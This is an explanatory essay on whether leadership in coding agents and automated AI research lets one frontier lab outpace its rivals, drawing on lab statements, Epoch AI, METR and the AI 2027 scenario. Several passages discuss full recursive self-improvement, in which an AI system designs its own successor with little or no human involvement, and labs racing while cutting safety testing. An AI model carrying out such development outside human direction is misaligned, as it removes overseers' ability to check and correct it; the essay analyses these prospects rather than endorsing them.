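# Does leadership in coding and automated AI research decide the competition among frontier AI labs?

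## Coding agents, AI research and rivalry between frontier labs

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to those models for many kinds of work, including programming, writing, scientific analysis and video, and a lab can lead in one without leading in the others. In most industries, rivals with different strengths compete less fiercely than rivals with the same ones, but some people in and around the labs think programming makes AI an exception. Much of AI research consists of writing and running software, so the lab whose models program best could use them in its own research, produce better models sooner and eventually pass its rivals in everything else. Others regard coding as a large and profitable market that is no more decisive than the rest.

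The answer matters for safety as well as profits. If one capability decides the competition, a lab that falls behind in it has a strong reason to hurry and to spend less time testing its models for dangers.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's agent is called Claude Code. *Loop engineering*, an Anthropic guide for users, gives the example of someone asking for a like button. The agent reads the project's files to see how the existing code works, writes the button, and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still behaves as it should. If a test fails, the agent can read the error message, change the code and try again. When it has something that appears to work, it returns the job to the person who asked. Anthropic's *How Claude Code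 works* divides this process into three phases that blend into one another: gathering context, taking action and verifying the results.

An ordinary chatbot could not verify the code it wrote. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how the company automates its own work, describes staff from 2023 to 2025 getting short snippets of code from a chatbot and pasting them into a text editor. A person then had to run the code and find out what was wrong with it. An agent runs the code itself, so it can keep working as long as the errors give it useful information.

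Coding agents can use the same loop for much larger jobs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computer cluster and a few lines of text. In about two hours, Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says such a repair normally takes two to three days. The account is Anthropic's own, and the company chose to publish this success as an example of its most open-ended tasks. It reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of such tasks in May 2026, as judged by a Claude model. But Claude was repairing software that Anthropic uses to train its models, rather than a product feature such as a like button.

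### How a lab makes a frontier model

Labs train large AI models rather than writing them line by line. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as grown more than designed, as Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. The lab sets up a network with a huge number of adjustable values, feeds it data, and runs an optimization procedure that repeatedly adjusts those values, using enormous computing power, until the outputs improve. People create the training code, the datasets, and the tests of the finished model. They also run many smaller experiments to learn which changes to include in the expensive final run.

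Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tried to list the tasks involved in AI R&D. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modeled on O\*NET, the database economists use to look up the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET itself was too coarse for the purpose. Its closest match to a frontier lab researcher has tasks as vague as analyzing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI instead compiled more than sixty specific tasks through a literature review and brainstorming, and sorted them into six phases. It presents the list as a first attempt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since used the six phases to classify what the company's own researchers do with coding agents.

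| Phase | What the lab does | Mostly code? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chooses what to work on, what to continue and where to put its resources | No |
| Design | Develops research ideas and turns them into engineering specifications | No |
| Build | Writes code and assembles datasets | Yes |
| Run | Carries out training and test runs, keeps the hardware healthy, serves models to users | Yes, along with operating the machines |
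| Analyze | Works out what experiments, finished models and outside research mean | Partly |
| Communicate | Passes on findings, feedback, status and decisions | No |

The answers in the last column follow from a division of labor that Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In their account, research engineers write the code for an experiment, watch for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, choose among ideas and allocate computing power. Analysis falls between the two roles, because plotting the results of a hundred training runs is programming but working out why one of them behaved strangely is not.

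OpenAI's usage data are consistent with this. In January 2026, its researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August, use had grown in every category, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. That fraction is weak evidence on its own because OpenAI measures output by volume of text. A decision about next month's experiments may take a paragraph while the code for them takes thousands of lines, so planning would look small even if agents did a good deal of it. OpenAI's explicit statement that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is more informative.

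The phases of research that don't consist of code limit how much a lab can gain from coding agents. As an invented example, suppose that coding takes 70% of the time in a research project and that agents make it ten times faster. The project then needs 30% + 7% = 37% of the original time, which makes it about 2.7 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 3.3 times faster. This limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, as human code review became the bottleneck when Claude wrote more of the company's code.

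### Partial automation and full recursive self-improvement

AI research automation means using AI systems to do the engineering and research that go into new AI models. Epoch AI rates how far each task in this work is automated on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists and a person mostly directs the work. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person corrects and approves the output. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

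Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. The idea goes back to the mid-1960s, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". People now use the term for very different things, which causes much of the public argument about it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, while Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor autonomously. RSI is already happening by OpenAI's definition but has not begun by Anthropic's. A clearer name for the autonomous version is "full" RSI, which OpenAI uses when it says that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

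*Iron Makes Iron*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose writer works at OpenAI, makes the same distinction in different terms. In "weak recursion", a technology plays an important part in producing more and better versions of itself. In "strong recursion", it plans and carries out the development of its successor alone. Strong recursion has never occurred, as far as the writer knows, but weak recursion is common. For example, metalsmiths used iron to make iron, and railroads carried the material for more railroads.

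The evidence from late 2026 points to partial automation. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from using AI as a research assistant. It also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. At OpenAI, researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has also set a date for an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026)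 describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes the gap between agents that respond to engineers' requests and agents that would manage the whole process. It also reports the objection that data and computing power will run short first. These are good reasons to doubt that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is near, but they matter less to the rivalry between labs, because a lab can pull ahead without full RSI. If its staff make every decision themselves but do research twice as fast as a competitor's staff, it still gains on that competitor. This advantage depends on a difference between the labs. If all of them have equally good agents and use them equally well, they all speed up and the ranking stays the same.

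### Why different strengths soften competition

Rivalry between labs is less intense when they specialize, meaning that each is strongest in different capabilities or markets. Suppose a software firm would pay $100 a month for lab A's coding agent and $70 for lab B's. Lab A can charge up to $30 more than lab B and still keep the customer. If a film studio values lab B's video model $30 a month more than lab A's, lab B can likewise charge it up to $30 more. Neither lab has much to gain from a price war, because cutting prices enough to win the other's customers would reduce its income from its own. If the two labs' products were identical, customers would choose the cheaper one, and prices would fall toward cost.

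Specialization also weakens the pressure to be first. If lab B releases a better video model, lab A loses little of its coding revenue and has no urgent need to respond. Real labs overlap more than this, because they all also sell a general assistant. How much their strengths differ is still an open empirical question. One of the questions in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* is how consistent the gap between leading and trailing models is across domains.

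Suppose that lab A's coding agents let it do every kind of research twice as fast as lab B, and that lab B is a year's work ahead in video. If both put the same effort into video, lab A does two years' worth of work in the next twelve months while lab B does one. Lab A has then caught up, and from that point it leads in both markets. Lab B's specialty protects it only for a while, and its only lasting defense is to match lab A in coding.

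Labs get to use their own coding agents first, even though customers can later buy the same tools. Toner and colleagues note that labs often use new models internally before releasing them, and that their staff know better than outsiders which tasks suit a model. The models behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were unreleased. This head start could be worth a great deal or very little, depending on how long it lasts and how much research the lab gets done in the meantime.

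Race intensity means how much effort labs make, how fast they move and how much risk they accept to be first. These can change independently. For example, a lab may spend far more on computing power and still test its models as carefully as before, or it may cut testing short while spending the same amount.

### The four claims

The argument from coding agents to a more dangerous race runs through four claims:

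1. Coding skill carries over to AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* asks its readers to assume that a great deal of AI research reduces to software engineering. For the phases of building and running this is close to true. For deciding and designing it is not, and even on the more mechanical tasks agents succeed far more often at some than at others. Anthropic's answer is that great ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

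2. Automated research speeds up AI progress. More code and more experiments have to turn into better models, and computing power, data or human judgment may run short before they do. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A weaker feedback could still separate one lab from another.

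3. The lead lasts. A head start decides little if rivals can copy the advance within weeks. Anthropic had METR's public report heavily redacted, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. So Anthropic thinks the knowledge is worth protecting. It also thinks that others could use it, which is a reason to doubt that such a lead would last once the details got out.

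4. Labs race harder and less safely as a result. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make developers automate as rapidly as they can, even where the developers themselves dislike the effects. Anthropic, writing about a possible pause in AI development, observes that whoever carries on while others stop could inherit the lead. Many of the people doing the work are worried too: IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The claim about racing depends less on the other three than it may seem to, because labs act on what they expect. If their leaders believe that coding decides the contest, they may cut corners to win it even if they are wrong.

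## The case that leadership in coding decides the wider contest

The idea that one AI lab could become impossible to catch is older than useful coding agents. In 2023, when Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, it told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which relayed a report by TechCrunch. A company raising money has a motive to say that the next few years will settle the contest, though Anthropic wrote of "companies" rather than a single winner. The prediction is about the years after 2026, so nobody can check it yet.

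The current version of the idea adds a reason why rivals could not catch up, which is that the leader's models would do its research. The argument has five premises:

1. Coding skill carries over to AI research.
2. Automated research speeds up AI progress.
3. Rivals don't get the same speedup at the same time.
4. Each improvement in the models makes the next round of research faster still, so an early lead grows.
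5. The research improves the lab's models at everything, including tasks that have nothing to do with programming.

If all five premises hold, the lab that leads in coding will eventually lead in video, science and every other market. Proponents emphasize different premises, and most don't go as far as this conclusion.

### From better code to better models

*Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, relies most on the first premise. Clark starts by observing that "AI systems are instantiated via software and software is made out of code". Models have become much better at writing code and can work for much longer before a person has to check on them. Many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person a few hours, and Clark thinks current models can handle tasks of that length. He concludes that AI can already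 automate large parts of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it.

Clark is less sure about research. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but his essay, like *When AI builds itself*, which he co-wrote, treats such ideas as a small part of progress. He adds that much research consists of repeating an experiment with different settings, and that a model can choose which settings to vary. He puts the chance that an AI system can build its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027.

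Clark has a stake in the subject. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he wanted to get Anthropic ahead of "the next big question", and Axios's interpretation was that Anthropic raised the issue partly to build its brand as the responsible lab. However, his essay relies mainly on public benchmarks and papers, which others can check, and he doesn't claim in it that the first lab to automate its research would win. He lists OpenAI, Anthropic and two startups as trying to automate AI research, and one of the startups had just raised $500 million to do so. A single winner could still emerge, but the number of competitors isn't evidence that one will.

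The argument that faster research leads to better models depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training computation a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier". If a lab needs a $10 million training run to solve 40% of a set of coding tasks, a multiplier of 2 lets it get the same result for $5 million. Amodei writes that every frontier lab regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. He guessed that together they came to roughly a factor of four per year. Labs use these gains to train smarter models while spending as much as before, or more.

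Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, assumes the first premise and concentrates on the second. He imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 look for entirely new ones. Coding agents would let the 800 search far more widely, but the results would depend on how many gains are left to find. If a vast number remained, ten times as many researchers might improve efficiency fortyfold in a year instead of fourfold. Ball thinks this is unlikely, because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. In that case, automation might raise the yearly improvement to eightfold, or only to 4.8-fold.

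These figures are easier to compare as research speeds. Efficiency gains multiply, so a lab that normally improves fourfold in a year would improve eightfold (4^1.5) if it worked at 1.5 times its normal speed. The 4.8-fold case corresponds to about 1.13 times the normal speed, and the fortyfold case to about 2.7 times. Ball's range therefore runs from a speedup that outsiders would hardly notice to one that would transform the field. He says only that it "could change the dynamics of AI competition", and he expects all the major American labs to automate at once.

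The labs already use agents enough for the question to matter in practice. Fortune reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. That ratio measures how much work the agents do, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

Amodei also gives the best support for the fifth premise. When a lab trains a model with more computing power, the results improve smoothly on a wide range of cognitive tasks. An efficiency gain has the same effect as more computing power, so it should also improve results across that range. But he calls the scaling curve a crude average, because models have different strengths. He also notes that reinforcement learning, in which a lab trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, had greatly improved results on "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as math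 and coding competitions. To the extent that automated research yields gains of this kind, a lab would pull further ahead in the subjects where it was already strong, and a rival's lead in video could last longer.

### Why a lead in video or search would not do the same

A lead in video, search or AI companions can earn a lab a lot of money to spend on chips and researchers. A lead in coding also earns money, and the lab can use its coding product to help build its next models, whether they are for video, search or companionship. The product can write training code and debug computer clusters, which a video model or an AI companion can't do.

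Models may also improve faster at AI research than at other things. Severin Field (2026) draws this conclusion in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* from interviews with 25 researchers at frontier labs and universities. One of his reasons is that a computer can automatically check whether code works, which gives labs a huge supply of reliable training feedback. Success in music or literature is largely subjective, and the engineers who build AI models are better judges of research than of poetry. There is also no automatic test for whether a conversation with a companion product comforted someone. Field's other reasons are that the leading labs are deliberately aiming at AI research, and that progress there improves the tool that produces further progress.

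In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought Research, points to another advantage. To learn to do research, an AI system needs examples of how people do it, and labs produce these examples themselves. A lab whose researchers work through its own agents could collect them as a by-product. Improving at video, by contrast, requires a lab to get much of its material from outside.

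Labs also have less need to sell a coding agent than a video model, because they can use the agent themselves. A video model earns nothing until it goes on sale, and rivals can then study what it does. Field describes a possible "incentive flip", the point at which a model speeds up research so much that keeping it private is worth more than selling it. Of the twenty interviewees who gave him a clear view on what labs would do with models that can carry out AI research, half expected labs to keep the most capable ones internal, four expected a full public release, and the rest expected a mixture, such as selling a weaker version.

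This matters for the third premise, because rivals can't buy an agent that a lab keeps to itself. But the researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2025 doubted that labs were hiding much more advanced systems, since labs' valuations depend on investors believing they have a technical edge. Davidson thinks this could change once internal systems drive most of a lab's research. The article states more bluntly that companies "stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first".

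### A worked example of a growing lead

The most detailed account of such an advantage is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts month by month the progress of an invented American company, OpenBrain. Its competitors start 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain trains a model that is good at many things but exceptionally good at AI research. By early 2026 the company is making algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI and, "more importantly", faster than its competitors. The scenario therefore depends most on the third premise, that rivals don't get the same speedup.

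AI 2027 uses "50% faster" to mean that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without AI, including the time it spends waiting for experiments to finish. This definition also lets readers calculate how quickly a lead would grow.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year at the normal pace of research. Lab A works at 1.5 times that pace and lab B at 1.2 times, and they start with the same efficiency and computing power. After a year, A has made 1.5 years of normal progress, so its efficiency has risen 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2-fold. B has made 1.2 years of normal progress, so its efficiency has risen 3^1.2 ≈ 3.7-fold. A is then 3.6 months of normal progress ahead, and B would need about 1.4 times as much computing power as A to match A's new model.

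At these speeds, A's lead grows by another 3.6 months every year. Even if B had started six months ahead, A would catch up after 20 months. But the gain is steady, and B could end it at any time by making its agents as good as A's.

The fourth premise makes A's lead grow faster. Suppose that each normal year of progress speeds up a lab's research by 20% of its starting speed. The 20% is invented, and the real strength of this feedback is in dispute. Suppose also, for simplicity, that speeds change only once a year. In the first year, A makes 1.5 years of progress, so its speed rises by 30%, from 1.5 to 1.95. B makes 1.2 years of progress, so its speed rises by 24%, from 1.2 to about 1.49. In the second year, A gains about 5.5 months on B, instead of the 3.6 it would gain without the feedback.

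The table shows A's lead in months of normal progress. The figure in brackets is A's efficiency divided by B's.

| Time elapsed | Research speeds stay fixed | Gains raise research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 months (1.4) | 3.6 months (1.4) |
| 2 years | 7.2 months (1.9) | 9.1 months (2.3) |
| 3 years | 10.8 months (2.7) | 17.4 months (4.9) |

After three years with feedback, B needs almost five times as much computing power to match A. But B has sped up too, so it reaches A's three-year level about 7.6 months after A did, compared with 9 months if the speeds had stayed fixed. Feedback doesn't necessarily lengthen the delay, but it makes each month of delay matter more, because the leader gets more done in that month.

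The same thing happens in *AI 2027*. In July 2027, the trailing American companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so they are about six months behind, much as they were at the start. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress has gone from about three times the normal speed to ten times. Its competitors see that they can no longer keep up and lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down.

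The scenario also describes how a lead in coding could spread to other skills. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human. They speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks. OpenBrain then has the copies build training exercises for the skills its AI still lacks, such as "research taste", meaning good judgment about what to study and which experiments to run. By June, the company's algorithmic progress is ten times as fast as normal.

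Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its usual pace, so OpenBrain's tenfold speedup makes overall progress only about five times faster. For labs A and B, the same adjustment cuts the first-year lead from 3.6 months to 1.8. The researchers also expect diminishing returns. At 100 times the normal speed, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before leveling off. A leader that reached that limit would stall while its followers caught up, unless it had already used its lead to find a better method or to shut them out.

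A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess and allows that the developments of 2027 could go about five times slower or faster. A July 2025 update moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

### Whether a growing lead becomes permanent

Amodei relies most on the fourth premise. He writes that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This is the clearest statement of the idea by the head of a frontier lab, but he offers it as "at least the possibility". He is also writing about the United States and China, in a scenario where export controls keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need. In the same essay, he expects both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency innovations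 soon, which makes the idea harder to apply to competition among labs.

Chips also account for much of OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*. By August 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but its AI speeds up research tenfold while OpenBrain's does so 25-fold. *AI 2027* says the gap is more likely to lengthen than to shorten. DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%, and new export controls are about to worsen DeepCent's position. It is hard to tell how much of the growing lead comes from better research agents and how much from having twice as many chips. Two American labs with similar computing power would be a cleaner test of the argument, because the lead would depend on one lab's agents staying better than the other's.

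Full automation of AI research could make a lead in coding less decisive. Anthropic expects that if AI systems come to design their own successors, the pace of progress will depend on computing power and on how quickly the systems find new efficiencies. The lab with the most chips might then overtake the lab whose coding agents first automated the research. A lead in coding would therefore matter most while people and agents still share the work, and a lab would have to use that period to turn its lead into other advantages, such as revenue or more computing power.

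Researchers close to the work disagree on whether anyone would win outright. Six of Field's 25 interviewees expected a winner-take-all contest, and one said the winner would gain "permanent control over the future of AI development". Sixteen expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would be self-reinforcing.

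## The case that coding is one profitable market among several

Coding can be a lab's most profitable product without deciding the wider competition. According to this view, coding became the first big market for AI agents because an agent can check code by running it and the buyers are technical and pay well. These are good reasons for a lab to start with coding, but they don't show that the lab that wins in coding will also win in video, medicine or office work.

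### Why coding came first

A coding agent can write and test code within minutes and repeat this thousands of times at little cost. The trade publication R&D World contrasts this with protein engineering, in which companies design new molecules that might become drugs. Scientists have to grow cells that make the new protein, purify it and measure how well it works. Stef van Grieken, who runs the protein-software company Cradle, told the publication that an experiment costs hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars and that results take weeks to months.

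Suppose one attempt at a coding problem takes five minutes and one round of protein experiments takes six weeks. In a year, a single agent could make about 100,000 attempts, while a laboratory would complete eight rounds. The laboratory can test many proteins in each round, but it can't use what it learns until the next round.

Biologists also have much less data for training a model. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, more than 180 million developers recorded close to a billion changes in a year. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, holds only about 246,000 protein structures determined by experiment. Van Grieken sells software to companies facing this shortage, so he has a reason to emphasize it, but these counts don't rely on his account.

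Speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took (Amdahl's law), so a lead in coding is worth less in fields such as protein design, where laboratory work takes most of the time. Suppose that designing and testing a protein takes two weeks of work at a computer and six weeks in the laboratory. Even if an AI lab's agents do the computer work instantly, the total falls only from eight weeks to six. A rival with years of its own experimental data could therefore hold its position against an AI lab with much better coding agents.

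Agents do help with the document and data work in drug development. At Novo Nordisk, drafting a clinical study report used to take a team of writers weeks and now takes minutes, but faster drafting doesn't shorten the trial itself.

AI research falls between coding and drug research in how fast ideas can be tested. A lab can quickly try a small change to its training code, but it may need a much larger and more expensive training run to learn whether the change improves a frontier model. The more a lab's progress depends on such runs, the less its coding agents can speed up that progress.

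Coding also came first for a commercial reason. Labs charge many business customers by the amount of text their models process, and an agent that works for hours processes far more than a chatbot. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, says in Hindustan Times' *The trillion dollar race to automate our entire lives* (March 2026) that he can have 15 to 50 conversations with agents at once, so the labs "sell me a lot more inference" (use of their models). His example was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Programmers were early to work this way, but the same pricing would make a reliable agent for accountants profitable too.

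### Where most of AI's value may come from

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that many AI leaders overrate the value of automating research. They note that American labor productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, roughly a fifth, to research and development. About half came from capital investment, such as more machinery for each worker, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge.

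The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labor overall as on research labor. An AI system that could do any job could therefore generate far more revenue outside research. Erdil and Barnett add that a company keeps only a small part of the value of its research, because much of the benefit goes to others. They advise labs to focus on ordinary office tasks, such as browsing the internet and using commercial software.

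They also doubt that AI will automate research before it automates ordinary jobs. Of the 14 tasks they examined in a medical scientist's job, they judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, which includes coding and writing. The others required abilities such as handling equipment, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will also be able to do most other jobs. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

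Erdil and Barnett's main argument about AI research is that ideas are of little use without experiments, and experiments need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of one input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure held for research effort and computing power, and the two started out equally important, a lab with a fixed number of chips could raise its research output only about fivefold (2^(0.7/0.3) ≈ 5), even with unlimited research effort.

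Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of this number for AI research, and manufacturing may be a poor guide. Even if the limit held, a lab that reached it first would do research up to five times as fast as its rivals.

The figures on economic growth have a similar gap, because they concern how much AI is worth to the whole economy, while labs compete over who gets to sell it. Research could account for a small share of AI's value and still determine which lab has the best models to sell for everything else. Erdil and Barnett's view of the labs depends more on their forecast that progress will come mainly from adding computing power. If that is right, a lab needs money for chips, which it can earn in any market. Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising income, whereas Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization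 risks* notes.

Both men expect AI to become powerful. Erdil argued in the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) that an intelligence explosion is implausible, but that AI will eventually make the economy double every year or two. He and Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate ordinary work and stands to gain if others agree with them. Barnett had not changed his mind by June 2026. He raised the objection about data and computing power that *RSI Is the New AGI* reports.

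### Slow adoption and weak feedback

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organizations have to change how they work before they can make full use of it. If they are right, a better model would not be enough to win every market. Hospitals, law firms and film studios would each need different products and different help adopting them, and a lab that knew one of these industries well could keep its customers for a long time.

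Other skeptics, including Naam, accept that AI already helps make better AI but think the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, calls the process "lossy" self-improvement because friction uses up part of each gain. *RSI Is the New AGI* also quotes Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA and thinks the process will take longer than Anthropic expects.

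Even with weak feedback, coding would be an ordinary market only if the speedup were small compared with other differences between labs, such as how many chips they have, or rivals got the same speedup soon afterwards.

### How much of the money comes from coding

Anthropic is the most useful company to examine because, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, its early focus on coding brought it to the front of the AI race and attracted business customers. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which an American company needs to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

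The accounts split this revenue by how customers pay rather than by what they use Claude for. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, puts usage charges at about 80% and subscriptions at about 20%. Customers can pay for coding either way, so the split doesn't show how much of the revenue comes from coding.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code was generating $2.5 billion in annualized revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its current pace. That was about 18% of Anthropic's total that month, $14 billion. Coding as a whole must have brought in more, because the Claude Code figure leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. Cursor, a coding tool that lets users switch between models from different labs, had passed $2 billion in annualized revenue of its own by March.

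| Period | Revenue covered | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Code, run rate | $2.5 billion | Hindustan Times |
| February 2026 | All of Anthropic, run rate | $14 billion | R&D World |
| May 2026 | All of Anthropic, run rate | $47 billion | R&D World |
| January to June 2026 | All of Anthropic, actual revenue | $16.29 billion | Financial Express |

Anthropic's total run rate more than tripled between February and May, so the 18% may be well out of date. Its revenue for July to September was $17 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion in the amended November 10 filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

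Spending per user points to a larger role for coding. In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, 华尔街见闻 reports. Comparing the heaviest users with the average non-user exaggerates the difference, but companies were not yet paying much for the typical office worker's use of Claude.

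OpenAI declined to disclose Codex's revenue in March 2026, when it was preparing to shift its focus toward coding and business users. It said Codex had more than two million weekly users then, and R&D World reports more than five million for early June. User counts can't be converted into a share of revenue, because some users pay $200 a month and others far less.

The labs are also trying to sell agents to people who don't code. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026 and says that customers adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Cowork had an easier start because Anthropic had far more customers by then. The company is also expanding into life sciences, healthcare, finance and law (Grandhi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*). In April, OpenAI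 released GPT-Rosalind, a model trained for biology and drug discovery, which suggests that a general model with excellent coding skills isn't enough for every field.

### What this view predicts

If coding is one market among several, different labs should continue to lead different markets. A lab that gets ahead in coding should not start improving faster than its rivals at everything else.

The consumer market so far fits the view that coding is one profitable market among several. In June 2026, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. However, Anthropic may be weak there by choice, because it has too little computing power to serve everyone and business users of its agents pay much more than consumers.

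Office work fits this view less well, because Anthropic's success in coding has helped it sell other products. Among customers that spend at least $100,000 a year, more than half now use both the company's developer platform and its own applications, such as Claude Code and Cowork, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*. The technology also carries over, since the new agents for scientists are built like coding agents, with a model connected to software that lets it open files, run tools and respond to the results. A more defensible version of this view is that a lead in coding spreads to other computer work that people can check quickly, but much less to fields such as drug design.

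Anthropic itself rejects the view that coding is just one market among several. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company told investors each version of Claude helps to build the next, "further strengthening our leadership position". In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. Yet Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because people disliked several of its models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. This is only weak evidence that coding isn't decisive, because OpenAI also has strong coding agents and one quarter is a short time.

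Yeni Şafak reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead in the market for long, which fits neither view well. If coding decided the contest, the leader should have pulled away, and if the labs were settling into separate specialties, each should have kept its own market. A third possibility is that their products are becoming interchangeable. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September. But customers don't yet treat all models as interchangeable. On the developer platform Vercel, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August, while Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending.

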